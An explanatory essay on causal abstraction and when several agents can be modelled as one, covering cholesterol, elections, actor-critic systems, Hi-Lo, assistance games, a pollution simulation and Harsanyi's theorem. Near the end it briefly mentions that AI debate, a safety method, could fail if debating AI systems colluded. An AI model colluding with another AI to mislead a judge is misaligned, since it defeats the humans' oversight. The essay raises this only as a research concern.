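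Rubenstein and colleagues place two conditions on ω. First, every coarse intervention must have at least one fine counterpart, so that it corresponds to something one could do. Second, ω must preserve order: if one fine intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. The second condition can fail when the coarse variable is the sum of two quantities. Suppose the first quantity is 1. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second fine intervention extends the first, but their coarse counterparts contradict each other because the sum can't be both 1 and 0.

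### Total cholesterol

Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease. When researchers put patients on diets that changed the total, some found that a higher total increased the risk of heart disease, and others found that it reduced the risk. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used this case to illustrate "ambiguous manipulations", and Rubenstein and colleagues retell it.

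Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk = 2·LDL − HDL, and that all patients start with 100 units of LDL and 50 of HDL.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| More LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| More HDL | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Both diets raise the total to 200, so ω sends both to the coarse intervention "set the total to 200". But one leads to a risk of 250 and the other to 100. The coarse intervention has no single effect, so no coarse model can make the square commute.

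The problem disappears if we permit only diets that change LDL, because the coarse model "risk = 2·total − 150" is then exact. If we permit only diets that change HDL, "risk = 300 − total" is exact. Two research groups could therefore each find a perfectly faithful model of total cholesterol and disagree about whether it is harmful.

The problem would also disappear if risk depended on LDL and HDL only through their sum, as in 2·LDL + 2·HDL. Both diets would then lead to a risk of 400. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models in which we average a group of causes and a group of effects. The averages form an exact coarse model if each cause's coefficients, added up across the effects, give the same total. With a single effect, this requires all the causes to have equal coefficients, but here they are 2 and −1. With two effects, the coefficients can differ. If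 a unit of LDL added 2 to one risk and 1 to another, and a unit of HDL added 0 and 3, each would add 3 to the combined risk, so the sum of LDL and HDL would predict it perfectly.

*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives a similar condition for medical treatments that come in several versions. Researchers may count the versions as one treatment if each person would have the same outcome under all of them.

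### Strong and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018) show in *Abstracting Causal Models* that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. In their example, each model is certain to end up in one particular state if left alone, the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, and τ sends every state of one model to the state in which the other ends up. With so few permitted interventions and such convenient probabilities, the definition hardly constrains the coarse model.

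Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in several steps. The match must hold whatever the probabilities of the external conditions, and every coarse state must have a fine counterpart. We also lose the freedom to choose ω, because τ determines it. To find what a fine intervention counts as, we take all the fine states compatible with it and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse intervention, that is its counterpart. Otherwise it has none. (The first of these repairs is unnecessary in the framework of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which imposes consistency independently of the probabilities.)

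One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, in which a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model records how many people in each group vote in favour and which side wins. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models. Fixing the votes of all 33 members of a group also has a counterpart in the coarse model, but making only voter 3 vote in favour does not, because it leaves the group's total open.

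A strong abstraction permits every coarse intervention and every fine intervention that has a coarse counterpart. This requirement is sometimes too strict. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its mass, velocity and height at the fine level and by its kinetic and potential energy at the coarse level. If we set only the mass, every combination of energies remains possible, since velocity and height could take any value. By the rule for ω, setting the mass therefore counts as no intervention at the coarse level. Yet doubling an object's mass doubles both of its energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, but it is a good one if we permit only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

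A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own block of fine variables, with no overlap between blocks. The coarse model ignores any fine variables outside these blocks. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the notion "perhaps the paradigmatic" one. They also conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture needs some conditions.

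Neural networks fit this definition badly because a single neuron may contribute to several concepts, and setting its value disturbs all of them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a more general theory for such cases. An ordinary intervention replaces the rule governing a variable, while this theory also allows interventions that edit the rule. Some families of these edits behave like ordinary interventions on new variables, such as directions in the space of a network's activations. A researcher can first translate the network into these variables without losing information, and then look for a constructive abstraction.

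Geiger and colleagues also show that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. In the cholesterol case, we could drop the other chemicals in the blood and combine LDL and HDL into a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers. A problem would arise only when we merged values, treating the pairs (150, 50) and (100, 100) as the same.

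### Approximate abstraction

Few useful summaries are exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) discuss a coarse model of the climate pattern El Niño that other researchers had built from maps of wind and sea surface temperature in the Pacific. It predicted the effects of changes in the wind only roughly. To measure the error in such a model, they compare two results for every permitted intervention and every setting of the external conditions. One comes from running the fine model and translating its outcome into coarse terms, and the other from translating the intervention and conditions first and then running the coarse model. Their measure is the largest distance between the two results, which is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

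For the two diets that raise total cholesterol to 200, the best coarse prediction by this standard is a risk of 175. It is wrong by 75 for both diets, and any other prediction would be further off for one of them.

The worst case may hardly ever happen. Someone could in principle set a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters with fans don't heat rooms that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a measure that weights each fine intervention by how likely someone is to use it to carry out the coarse one. If four in five diets that raise the total to 200 do so through LDL, a prediction of 250 is wrong by only 30 on average.

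A coarse model with a small average error can still mispredict an agent's choices. If one option is worth 4.1 and another 4, a model that undervalues only the first by 0.2 will predict the wrong choice. Errors can also grow when we change level. If 50 of 99 voters are in favour, a fine model that gets a single vote wrong may get the winner wrong. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure distance, since different people care about different variables. For testing a claim about a goal, a sensible measure would be the utility lost by acting on the coarse model.

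### When the map does the work

So far the maps have been simple, such as totals and averages. If τ can be any function, faithfulness is easy to achieve. Consider a counter that goes up by one every second, and a chess program that plays against itself without any randomness. Let τ map the number n to the program's state after n steps. Adding one to the counter and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then running the program for one step. The square commutes, but the counter isn't playing chess, because whoever worked out τ did all the computing.

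Interventions seem to help here. If somebody moved a bishop in the middle of the game, the board might reach a position that the program never reaches by itself, and no number on the counter would correspond to it. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a neural network has enough states to get around this. They allow researchers to translate each layer of a network into new variables by any reversible function, however complicated. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

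- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. The permitted interventions are those that replace part of a state with the value it would have had on another input. The first two assumptions ensure that the translation can be used to recover the input from any state and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The third ensures that, after an intervention, some state yields the output the algorithm requires.

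Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy such translations are to find in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and ends just as one of them is giving something to the other, and a language model must supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers trained a translation on some examples and then checked how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's. With a complex non-linear translation, the match was perfect even for untrained language models with random weights. The researchers could also match the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

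One of three algorithms failed to match in a second task, which asks whether two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. It stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were not powerful enough.

One response to the theorem is to require that a translation work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof amounts to extreme overfitting, since it relies on perfect knowledge of the network. In the name task, the translation failed on test sentences with names absent from training. This is a good reason to test on new material, but such testing is not a complete defence, because the translations did work on new sentences with familiar names.

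Another response is to permit only simple translations. Linear ones came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. Linear translations also sometimes did better than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. They could also miss concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are encoded this way. A compromise would be to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has found a principled way to set the relative weights.

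The objection is much weaker when somebody chooses the map for independent reasons before seeing the results. For example, nobody designed the total number of votes to make a particular theory of voting come out true. The objection is strongest when an algorithm searches a large family of maps for one that fits.

Faithfulness is also too easy to achieve when the map is too crude. Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that a map that collapses every fine state into one trivially satisfies consistency conditions. They let each field decide which coarse-grainings are admissible.

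### What counts as an intervention

The definitions of abstraction also assume that we know which intervention in a model corresponds to a given action in the world. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that matching actions to interventions can make a causal model impossible to refute.

Suppose a doctor believes that each additional unit of total cholesterol adds 2 to the risk of heart disease. A patient goes on a diet that raises HDL, and the risk falls. The doctor could reply that the diet did not really intervene on total cholesterol, because a real intervention would have raised the risk. This is circular, since the doctor uses the model's predictions to decide which actions count as tests of it. If actions are matched to interventions in this circular way, every model that correctly describes the system when nobody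 interferes is also correct about interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* lists four appealing requirements for matching actions to interventions and proves that any interpretation that meets all four is circular. It then develops five non-circular interpretations, each of which gives up at least one requirement but allows actions to prove a model wrong.

Abstraction faces the same danger, because we can make almost any coarse model fit the result if we may decide after an experiment what a fine intervention counted as at the coarse level. The rule by which τ determines ω removes that freedom within the mathematics. But someone still has to specify, before the experiment, which fine intervention a given diet or advertisement counts as.

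### Faithfulness and goals

To claim that a coarse goal is faithful to the fine level, we must therefore say which interventions and maps we permit. In the case of the founder who manages her own company, a coarse model in which the company maximises its value might correctly predict how it responds to a change in the price of its materials. But if she sells some of her shares, she buys more carpets, and we cannot explain why with a model that has no variable for ownership. "The company wants to maximise its value" may therefore be a faithful summary for someone who sells it materials but a misleading one for someone thinking of buying its shares.

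The choice of map matters just as much. If we could redefine "value" after watching the company, we could give a high value to whatever the founder did. So we have to define it beforehand, and the definition has to be too simple to have her behaviour built into it.

Even an exact coarse model may not preserve the content of a goal. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can drop any variable that affects nothing else in the model and still predict exactly what interventions do to the remaining variables. The correctness of the thermometer's reading is such a variable. Without it, the model still correctly predicts how changes to the blueprint affect the thermometer, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure ascribes a different goal to the designer.

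Jørgensen and colleagues point out that earlier work on causal abstraction, including these definitions, deals with models that contain no agents. Its interventions set the values of variables such as cholesterol levels and votes, but the tests for a goal change the rules by which the environment responds and check whether a policy changes with them.

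## Treating several decision makers as one

A coarse model that treats several agents as one has to predict how they adapt as well as what they do. Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to models in which some mechanisms respond to others, in a framework they presented at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2026. In their account, a group is a collective agent if a faithful coarse model represents it as one decision maker with one utility function. The members need not share that utility function or have a leader.

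### What makes a mechanism an agent

Their definition of an agent starts from a "rationality relation", an idea taken from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Let a context be one setting of every mechanism except the one in question. For each context, the relation lists the policies that an agent with a given utility function might adopt. If agents choose best responses, the relation may list several policies, because policies can tie. A relation for less careful agents could list every policy within some distance ε of the best. A relation could even describe players who minimise their own utility, as *Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out, so "rational" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a relation.

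A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a relation and a utility function, if its policy is on the list in every context. The mouse on the ice counts as a best-responding agent that wants cheese because it would choose the correct direction no matter how slippery the floor was or where the cheese usually was. A mouse that always ran to the right would also choose correctly in many contexts, but not in all of them.

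Kenton and colleagues represented utilities as variables in the model, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues define them as functions of the variables. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each had a separate utility variable, the two variables would be logically connected, and a causal model has no proper way to represent a logical connection.

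Every policy is optimal under a constant utility function, so this definition counts every mechanism as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts given the same observations. The rock in the pipe does not qualify, because it never changes.

The added condition constrains the mechanism's behaviour but not the utility function, so anything that adapts at all satisfies it. For example, the shape of a riverbed determines how much water flows past a town after a given amount of rain. If the climate becomes wetter for a few centuries, the river cuts a new bed, and the same rainfall then produces a different flow. The rule that links rain to flow has responded to a change in the mechanism of rainfall. With a constant utility function, every riverbed is a best response, so the riverbed counts as a non-trivial agent.

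A stricter definition could require two contexts with no best response in common, so that the utility function itself forces a change of policy. The mouse would meet this definition, since its only best response is to head right in some contexts and left in others. No mechanism with a constant utility function could meet it.

### Matching two models that contain agents

Jørgensen and colleagues connect a fine model with a coarse one block by block, as in a constructive abstraction. They call the assignment of blocks a variable alignment. Each block has its own part of the value map τ. It also has an intervention map, part of ω, that turns a setting of the block's mechanisms into a setting of the coarse mechanism. For instance, if a block contains the choices of both members of a couple, ω maps their two individual policies to one policy for the couple.

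The coarse model is a "mechanised abstraction" if the two levels agree for every intervention that ω translates, including doing nothing. A game may have several equilibria, so each level yields a set of probability distributions, one for each equilibrium, and the two sets must be the same after τ translates the fine one. In a strong mechanised abstraction, every setting of every coarse mechanism also has a fine counterpart.

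The map ω translates only settings of whole blocks, so an experiment that changes one person's policy and leaves the other's free has no counterpart in a model of the couple. Unlike in Beckers and Halpern's definition, τ does not determine ω. Jørgensen and colleagues require only that ω work block by block, because they think any further restrictions should come from the application.

The solutions of these models are equilibria, so the framework applies however the agents reach them. It cannot describe learning systems that never reach an equilibrium, such as some that train together and keep cycling through strategies as each responds to the others.

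### The actor and the critic

In the simplest actor-critic system, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, which affects whether state 0 or state 1 follows. The reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's utility increases as the squared difference between that prediction and the actual reward decreases.

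Suppose that action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The critic outputs (0.2, 0.7), and the actor picks action 1. If we raise the first probability to 0.9, the critic outputs (0.9, 0.7), and the actor switches to action 0. The coarse model leaves out the critic and both of these utilities. It contains only the action, the state, the reward and a single agent that picks the action with the higher expected reward.

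| Intervention | Chance of state 1 after each action | Critic's report | Actor's choice | Coarse agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.7 | (0.2, 0.7) | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the first chance | 0.9, 0.7 | (0.9, 0.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the rewards of the two states | 0.2, 0.7 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the critic's report | 0.2, 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0 | No counterpart |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the result in the first three rows holds for any rewards and probabilities. The coarse agent always makes the same choice as the actor, and the coarse model is always a strong mechanised abstraction of the fine one.

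In the last row, an experimenter makes the critic report (1, 0). The actor follows this advice and earns 0.2 on average when it could have earned 0.7. The coarse model has no variable for the critic, so it makes no prediction about this case and doesn't get it wrong. Putting the critic in the same block as the action wouldn't change this, because ω would then translate only interventions that set both policies.

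This row also explains how the pair can have a goal that the actor lacks. To be an agent that wants reward, the actor would have to respond well to reward in every context, but it fails when the critic's report is wrong. Those are the only contexts in which it fails, and the coarse model leaves them out, so the mechanism in that model always picks the more rewarding action. The coarse ascription "it wants reward" is therefore sound for someone who can change only the environment, but an engineer who may have to repair a faulty critic needs the fine description.

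Kenton and colleagues examined this system because of a puzzle raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers use diagrams of decision problems to work out what an agent has an incentive to control. If a diagram has only one agent, that agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. One plausible diagram of an actor-critic system treats the critic as the only agent. The state and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's report to its utility, so the diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence either, although in practice such systems try to influence both.

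Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents. If we change how actions lead to states, the actor doesn't respond when the critic's policy is held fixed, but the critic does respond when the actor is held fixed. This ruled out the diagram with a single critic, but the standard analysis of incentives doesn't cover two agents. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram, in which a single agent seeks reward and has the expected incentives, and said it was accurate too. They gave no argument for this, but Jørgensen and colleagues' proof supplies one.

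The proof relies on the critic being right about both actions, which is more than best response requires. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action that the actor takes. If the critic instead reports (0.2, 0) in the first row of the table, the actor picks action 0, and the critic's prediction of 0.2 is correct on average. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but the pair gets 0.2 and never learns that action 1 is better. Jørgensen and colleagues' equations for the critic exclude this outcome. In a real system, the actor would have to try both actions occasionally, so that the critic's only best response is to be right about both.

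### Partners who want the same thing

Two results about members with the same utility seem to contradict each other. One might expect such members to form a collective agent easily if members with different utilities can form one.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the assistance game as a model of how a robot should serve a person. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from what the person does. Kenton and colleagues considered a version in which each makes two decisions. They found that their procedure, which merges agents that share a utility function, assigns all four decisions to a single agent.

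Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because the human and the robot are separate agents. They suggest that a condition called "sufficient recall" might tell them apart. An agent has sufficient recall if its decisions do not depend on each other's policies in a circle. The human and the robot would fail this test as a single agent, because what the human should do depends on how the robot will interpret it, and how the robot should interpret it depends on what the human tends to do. However, a forgetful person may also lack sufficient recall and would then count as two agents.

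A result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also supports the single-agent reading. They prove that one can find the best pair of policies by solving a problem with a single decision maker. This imaginary coordinator sees only what both players see, and tells the human in advance what to do for each thing she might turn out to want. But they add that finding the best pair does not solve the game. The pair shows what the two could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand, which real players may not manage.

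The second result, by Jørgensen and colleagues, is an example in which treating two players as one agent fails. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If each plays a best response, there are two equilibria, (0, 0) and (1, 1), because a player who switches alone receives nothing. A single agent who controlled both choices would always pick (1, 1). The fine model, with two players, therefore has two solutions, while the coarse model, with one agent, has only one, so the coarse model is not a mechanised abstraction.

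Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. *Team Reasoning* describes a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses the better option with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of only 2/3. Jørgensen and colleagues' version doesn't have this equilibrium because it excludes random policies. Few people would have trouble choosing well in Hi-Lo. According to the theory of team reasoning, this is because people don't always reason by individual best response.

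Kenton and colleagues' procedure would also find one agent in Hi-Lo, because each player responds to the same utility when we hold the other fixed. So the two results don't contradict each other. The procedure only identifies the utility that the decisions serve, while Jørgensen and colleagues also require the pair to reach the outcome a single agent would.

The assistance game can go wrong in the same way. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. In the natural equilibrium, a human who wants only paperclips makes two and the robot makes 90 more, for a total value of 92. In another equilibrium the code is reversed, and two staples mean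 "make paperclips". The same human then makes two worthless staples and gets 90 paperclips. She can't improve on this alone, because if she made two paperclips the robot would make 90 staples. A single agent in control of both would make paperclips at both steps and get 92.

The same example shows that a member's behaviour may make sense only as part of the pair's. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone should make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, rather than one of each item, which are worth 1. But a robot that saw her make two paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8, whereas if it saw her make one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Someone who saw only what she made would conclude that she had no preference between paperclips and staples.

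### First movers

Whether the Hi-Lo players form a collective agent depends on how they reason. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider "first-mover rationality", in which an agent chooses on the assumption that the others will then adapt to its choice. This requires beliefs about which other mechanisms are agents and what they want. In Hi-Lo, a first mover expects a payoff of 2 from choosing 1 and a payoff of 1 from choosing 0, so both players choose 1 and the only solution is (1, 1), as for a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the coarse model, with one best-responding agent, is then a strong mechanised abstraction of the fine model with two first movers.

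This conclusion also assumes a common rule for breaking ties, which partners may need to behave as one agent even if they share a goal. An abstraction has to hold under every permitted intervention, and here the experimenter may change the payoffs so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) both pay 1. Each first mover is then indifferent, so one may choose 0 and the other 1, and they get nothing. If both chose the lower number whenever they were indifferent, they would avoid this problem but fail in a game that pays only if the choices differ. A shared ranking of pairs of choices would always work, provided each player played their own part in the highest-ranked of the best pairs.

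First movers' unity also has a drawback. If an experimenter forces one player to choose 0, the other still chooses 1, expecting the first to adapt, and gets nothing. A best responder would switch to 0 and receive 1. The coarse model doesn't show this weakness, because ω translates only changes to both players' policies at once. As with the critic, the coarse model omits the interventions that would show that the parts are separate.

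We can also keep the collective agent by requiring less rationality of it. A single agent that controls both choices but only ever considers changing one at a time could get stuck at (0, 0), just as two best responders can. If the coarse model uses this weaker rationality relation, it again has the same solutions as the fine one. We therefore can't say whether two partners are one agent until we have chosen a rationality relation for each level, and calling them one agent tells us little if we may choose a very weak relation.

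Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also fail to identify an agent that reasons as a first mover. They describe two agents, each of whose utility depends on what the other does. The first agent's decision affects its own utility only through the second agent's response to its policy. An employer's bonus scheme might work like this if bonuses cost her next to nothing and she cares only about how hard her staff work. The procedure assumes best response, in which each agent takes the other's policy as given. Under that assumption the employer has no reason to prefer one scheme to another, and the procedure labels such a decision a chance variable.

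### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result for telling in advance when a collective agent cannot arise. Let S\* be a coarse variable in a strong mechanised abstraction. The mechanism of S\* is not a non-trivial agent if the fine mechanisms in the block of S\* never respond to any other mechanism and τ is injective on the direct causes of S\*, meaning that it never merges two of their fine states into one coarse state.

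The proof compares any two coarse contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some fine intervention. Neither intervention touches the block of S\*, and the mechanisms in the block don't respond, so the block depends on its causes in the same way in both contexts. Since τ merges no states of these causes, their coarse state determines their fine state. S\* therefore also depends on its coarse causes in the same way in both contexts. The coarse model must match this dependence, so S\* doesn't respond to anything.

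τ must be injective, because otherwise a system that never adapts can count as an agent. For example, a barrier at the entrance to a car park follows a fixed rule: it opens for cars and stays shut for lorries. A coarse description merges cars and lorries into "vehicle", but its mechanism for traffic still records how common each type is. When half of the vehicles are cars, the barrier opens for a vehicle with probability 1/2. When all of them are cars, it opens every time. At the coarse level, the barrier's policy has changed in response to the traffic, so the barrier counts as a non-trivial agent (with a constant utility function).

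The barrier may even seem to have the goal of making a profit. Suppose that cars pay for parking, lorries damage the surface, and each day's traffic is either all cars or all lorries. A coarse observer would see a barrier that lets vehicles in on days when they are profitable and keeps them out when they aren't. To expose the mistake, one would have to change what makes vehicles profitable, for example by strengthening the surface and charging lorries. The barrier would still keep lorries out, even though they were now profitable.

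The proof also needs the coarse causes of S\* to cover everything the block depends on, a condition that the proposition doesn't state. Suppose that the coarse model leaves out the vehicles and records only the fee on a given day and whether the barrier opens. Lorry drivers know the company's usual fees and stay away if these are high, so how often the barrier opens depends on the fee policy, and the barrier seems to respond to that policy. There are no merged states here, because the type of vehicle is missing altogether.

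With this condition added, a responsive whole needs at least one responsive part, unless the coarse description blurs or drops what the parts respond to. This holds whichever definition of a non-trivial agent we use, because the proof shows that S\* doesn't adapt at all. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and so became a collective agent. This proposition covers only blocks in which nothing adapts, but training makes debaters adapt to each other, so ruling out collusion would take a stronger theorem.

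### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues used their simulation of countries that vote on pollution to test how well a collective agent can approximate a group. Each country has between 99 and 412 citizens. A citizen's utility is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from person to person. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, since it comes with production, but suffer from pollution everywhere. The interventions lower a by a different amount for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign might.

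At the fine level, the outcome of the votes is an equilibrium among all the citizens. At the coarse level, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². Its best response is

q = α/2 − δ·Q, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions change only α. For most procedures, they estimated δ by observing how a country's pollution varied with the world total while its own citizens' preferences stayed the same. They then trained a neural network to act as ω, converting the changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of α for each country. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would have resulted without any intervention. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

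| Voting procedure | Error of the collective-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure, citizens report their utility functions, and payments make honest reporting their best option. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of the reported utilities. A sum of functions of the form a·q − b·q² − d·Q² has the same form, with coefficients A, B and D that are the sums of the individual a, b and d. So we know without a simulation that each country is exactly the kind of agent the coarse model describes. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning of ω, so it is a useful baseline for the other procedures.

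Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. No exact coarse model is known here. The error of 0.142, 89 per cent less than the baseline's, shows that pollution depends on preferences in a way that a network can learn. This is a weaker claim than that the countries have goals. We can rearrange the coarse agent's best response to give α = 2(q + δ·Q), so whatever pollution levels the five countries end up with, some values of α reproduce them exactly. The network may use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set the α of any country. Even a country that polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less would therefore pass the test, as long as it did so predictably.

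Jørgensen and colleagues' definition is stricter than their simulation because it requires ω to work block by block, so a country's α could depend only on its own citizens. We could then test the model's prediction that, if a country's citizens kept the same preferences, its pollution would fall along a straight line as the world total rose. Under median voting this can be only roughly true, because a change in the world total may change which citizen is the median voter. We would learn more about collective agency from how closely each country follows its line than from the errors in the table.

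Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and the five winners' utility functions determine the equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues take the large error as a sign that an ω is hard to learn for this procedure. The network is not given the winners' identities, but it is scored on how well it predicts the results of individual draws. In the country with 412 citizens, the baseline is off by 1.694 on average, compared with 0.468 under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, where only the interventions change the outcome. Most of the error must therefore come from the lottery. If the two sources of error combine as independent errors usually do, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would be off by about 1.63, only 4 per cent better than the baseline. The network did worse than that, probably because it had fitted chance features of the draws it trained on.

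So the score of 5.077 is poor evidence that there is no collective agent. Once we know who won the lottery, each country is again exactly an agent, with the winner's utility function. Before the draw, no single utility function describes the country, because an agent with fixed preferences would choose one level of pollution, whereas the lottery produces a range. This follows from the definition, whatever the network's score. A country might still behave like an agent on average. One could test this by repeating the lottery many times for each intervention and checking whether the average pollution follows the coarse model.

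## When members' goals combine into a group goal

In the pollution simulation, countries that used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure added up their citizens' utilities. Most groups instead vote, bargain or compete, and the result need not be a goal.

Suppose three friends choose a holiday by majority vote.

| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Beach | City | Mountains |
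| Ben | City | Mountains | Beach |
| Carla | Mountains | Beach | City |

Three friends vote on whether to go to the beach, the city or the mountains. Ana and Carla prefer the beach to the city, Ana and Ben prefer the city to the mountains, and Ben and Carla prefer the mountains to the beach. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to give the beach a higher number than the city, the city a higher number than the mountains, and the mountains a higher number than the beach. So the votes don't combine into a group goal, even though each friend has a goal.

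Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results by choosing which pair the friends vote on first. If they vote on beach against city and then put the winner up against the mountains, they go to the mountains, and an observer could easily mistake that result for what the group wanted.

Majority cycles arise only when people disagree in certain ways. Suppose the options lie along a line, as pollution levels do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed that an odd number of such voters will never produce a cycle, because the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. The citizens in the pollution simulation have preferences of this kind, but the three friends do not.

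### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under four conditions, a group's goal has to be a weighted sum of its members' goals:

- Each member ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility.
- So does the group.
- The members and the group all use the same probabilities.
- If every member prefers one lottery to another, so does the group, and if every member is indifferent, so is the group. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)

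The group's utility function is then w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … plus a constant, where the u's are the members' utility functions and the w's are fixed weights.

Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility for a lottery can depend only on theirs. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between that member's expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. This also holds for mixtures in any other proportion. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, because only a function of that form preserves mixtures in every proportion.

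If each of the three friends gives 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, and the friends are weighted equally, every destination scores 3. The group is then indifferent between the destinations, whereas the majority's preferences formed a cycle. If Ana liked the city almost as much as the beach and gave it 1.9, the city would win with 3.9. The majority votes would stay the same, because a vote doesn't record how strongly somebody feels.

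The theorem does not determine the weights. They have no meaning until someone fixes a scale for each member's utilities, because doubling Ana's utilities and halving her weight yields the same group goal. For the couple choosing between opera and football, the weighted sum is 2w₁ + w₂ if both go to the opera and w₁ + 2w₂ if both go to the football. These are equal only if w₁ = w₂, so "they want to be together" is the couple's whole goal only if both people count equally. If the first person's weight were 2 and the second's were 1, the opera would score 5 and the football 4, and the coarse description, which records only "together" or "apart", could not express the difference.

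Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the condition that the group should maximise expected utility. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. No weighted sum allows this, because a coin toss is never worth more than the better of its two outcomes. One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "she got it in a fair draw" differs from "she got it because her father chose her". The parent's preference then fits a weighted sum, but only at this finer level of description.

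### Members with different beliefs

The theorem fails if people use different probabilities. Suppose Dora and Emil own a café together and are thinking of staking it on a football match. If the Reds win, Dora gets the café, and if the Blues win, Emil gets it. Each values sole ownership at 10, joint ownership at 6 and losing the café at 0. Dora thinks the Reds will win with probability 0.9, and Emil thinks the same of the Blues. Both therefore value the bet at 9 and prefer it to joint ownership.

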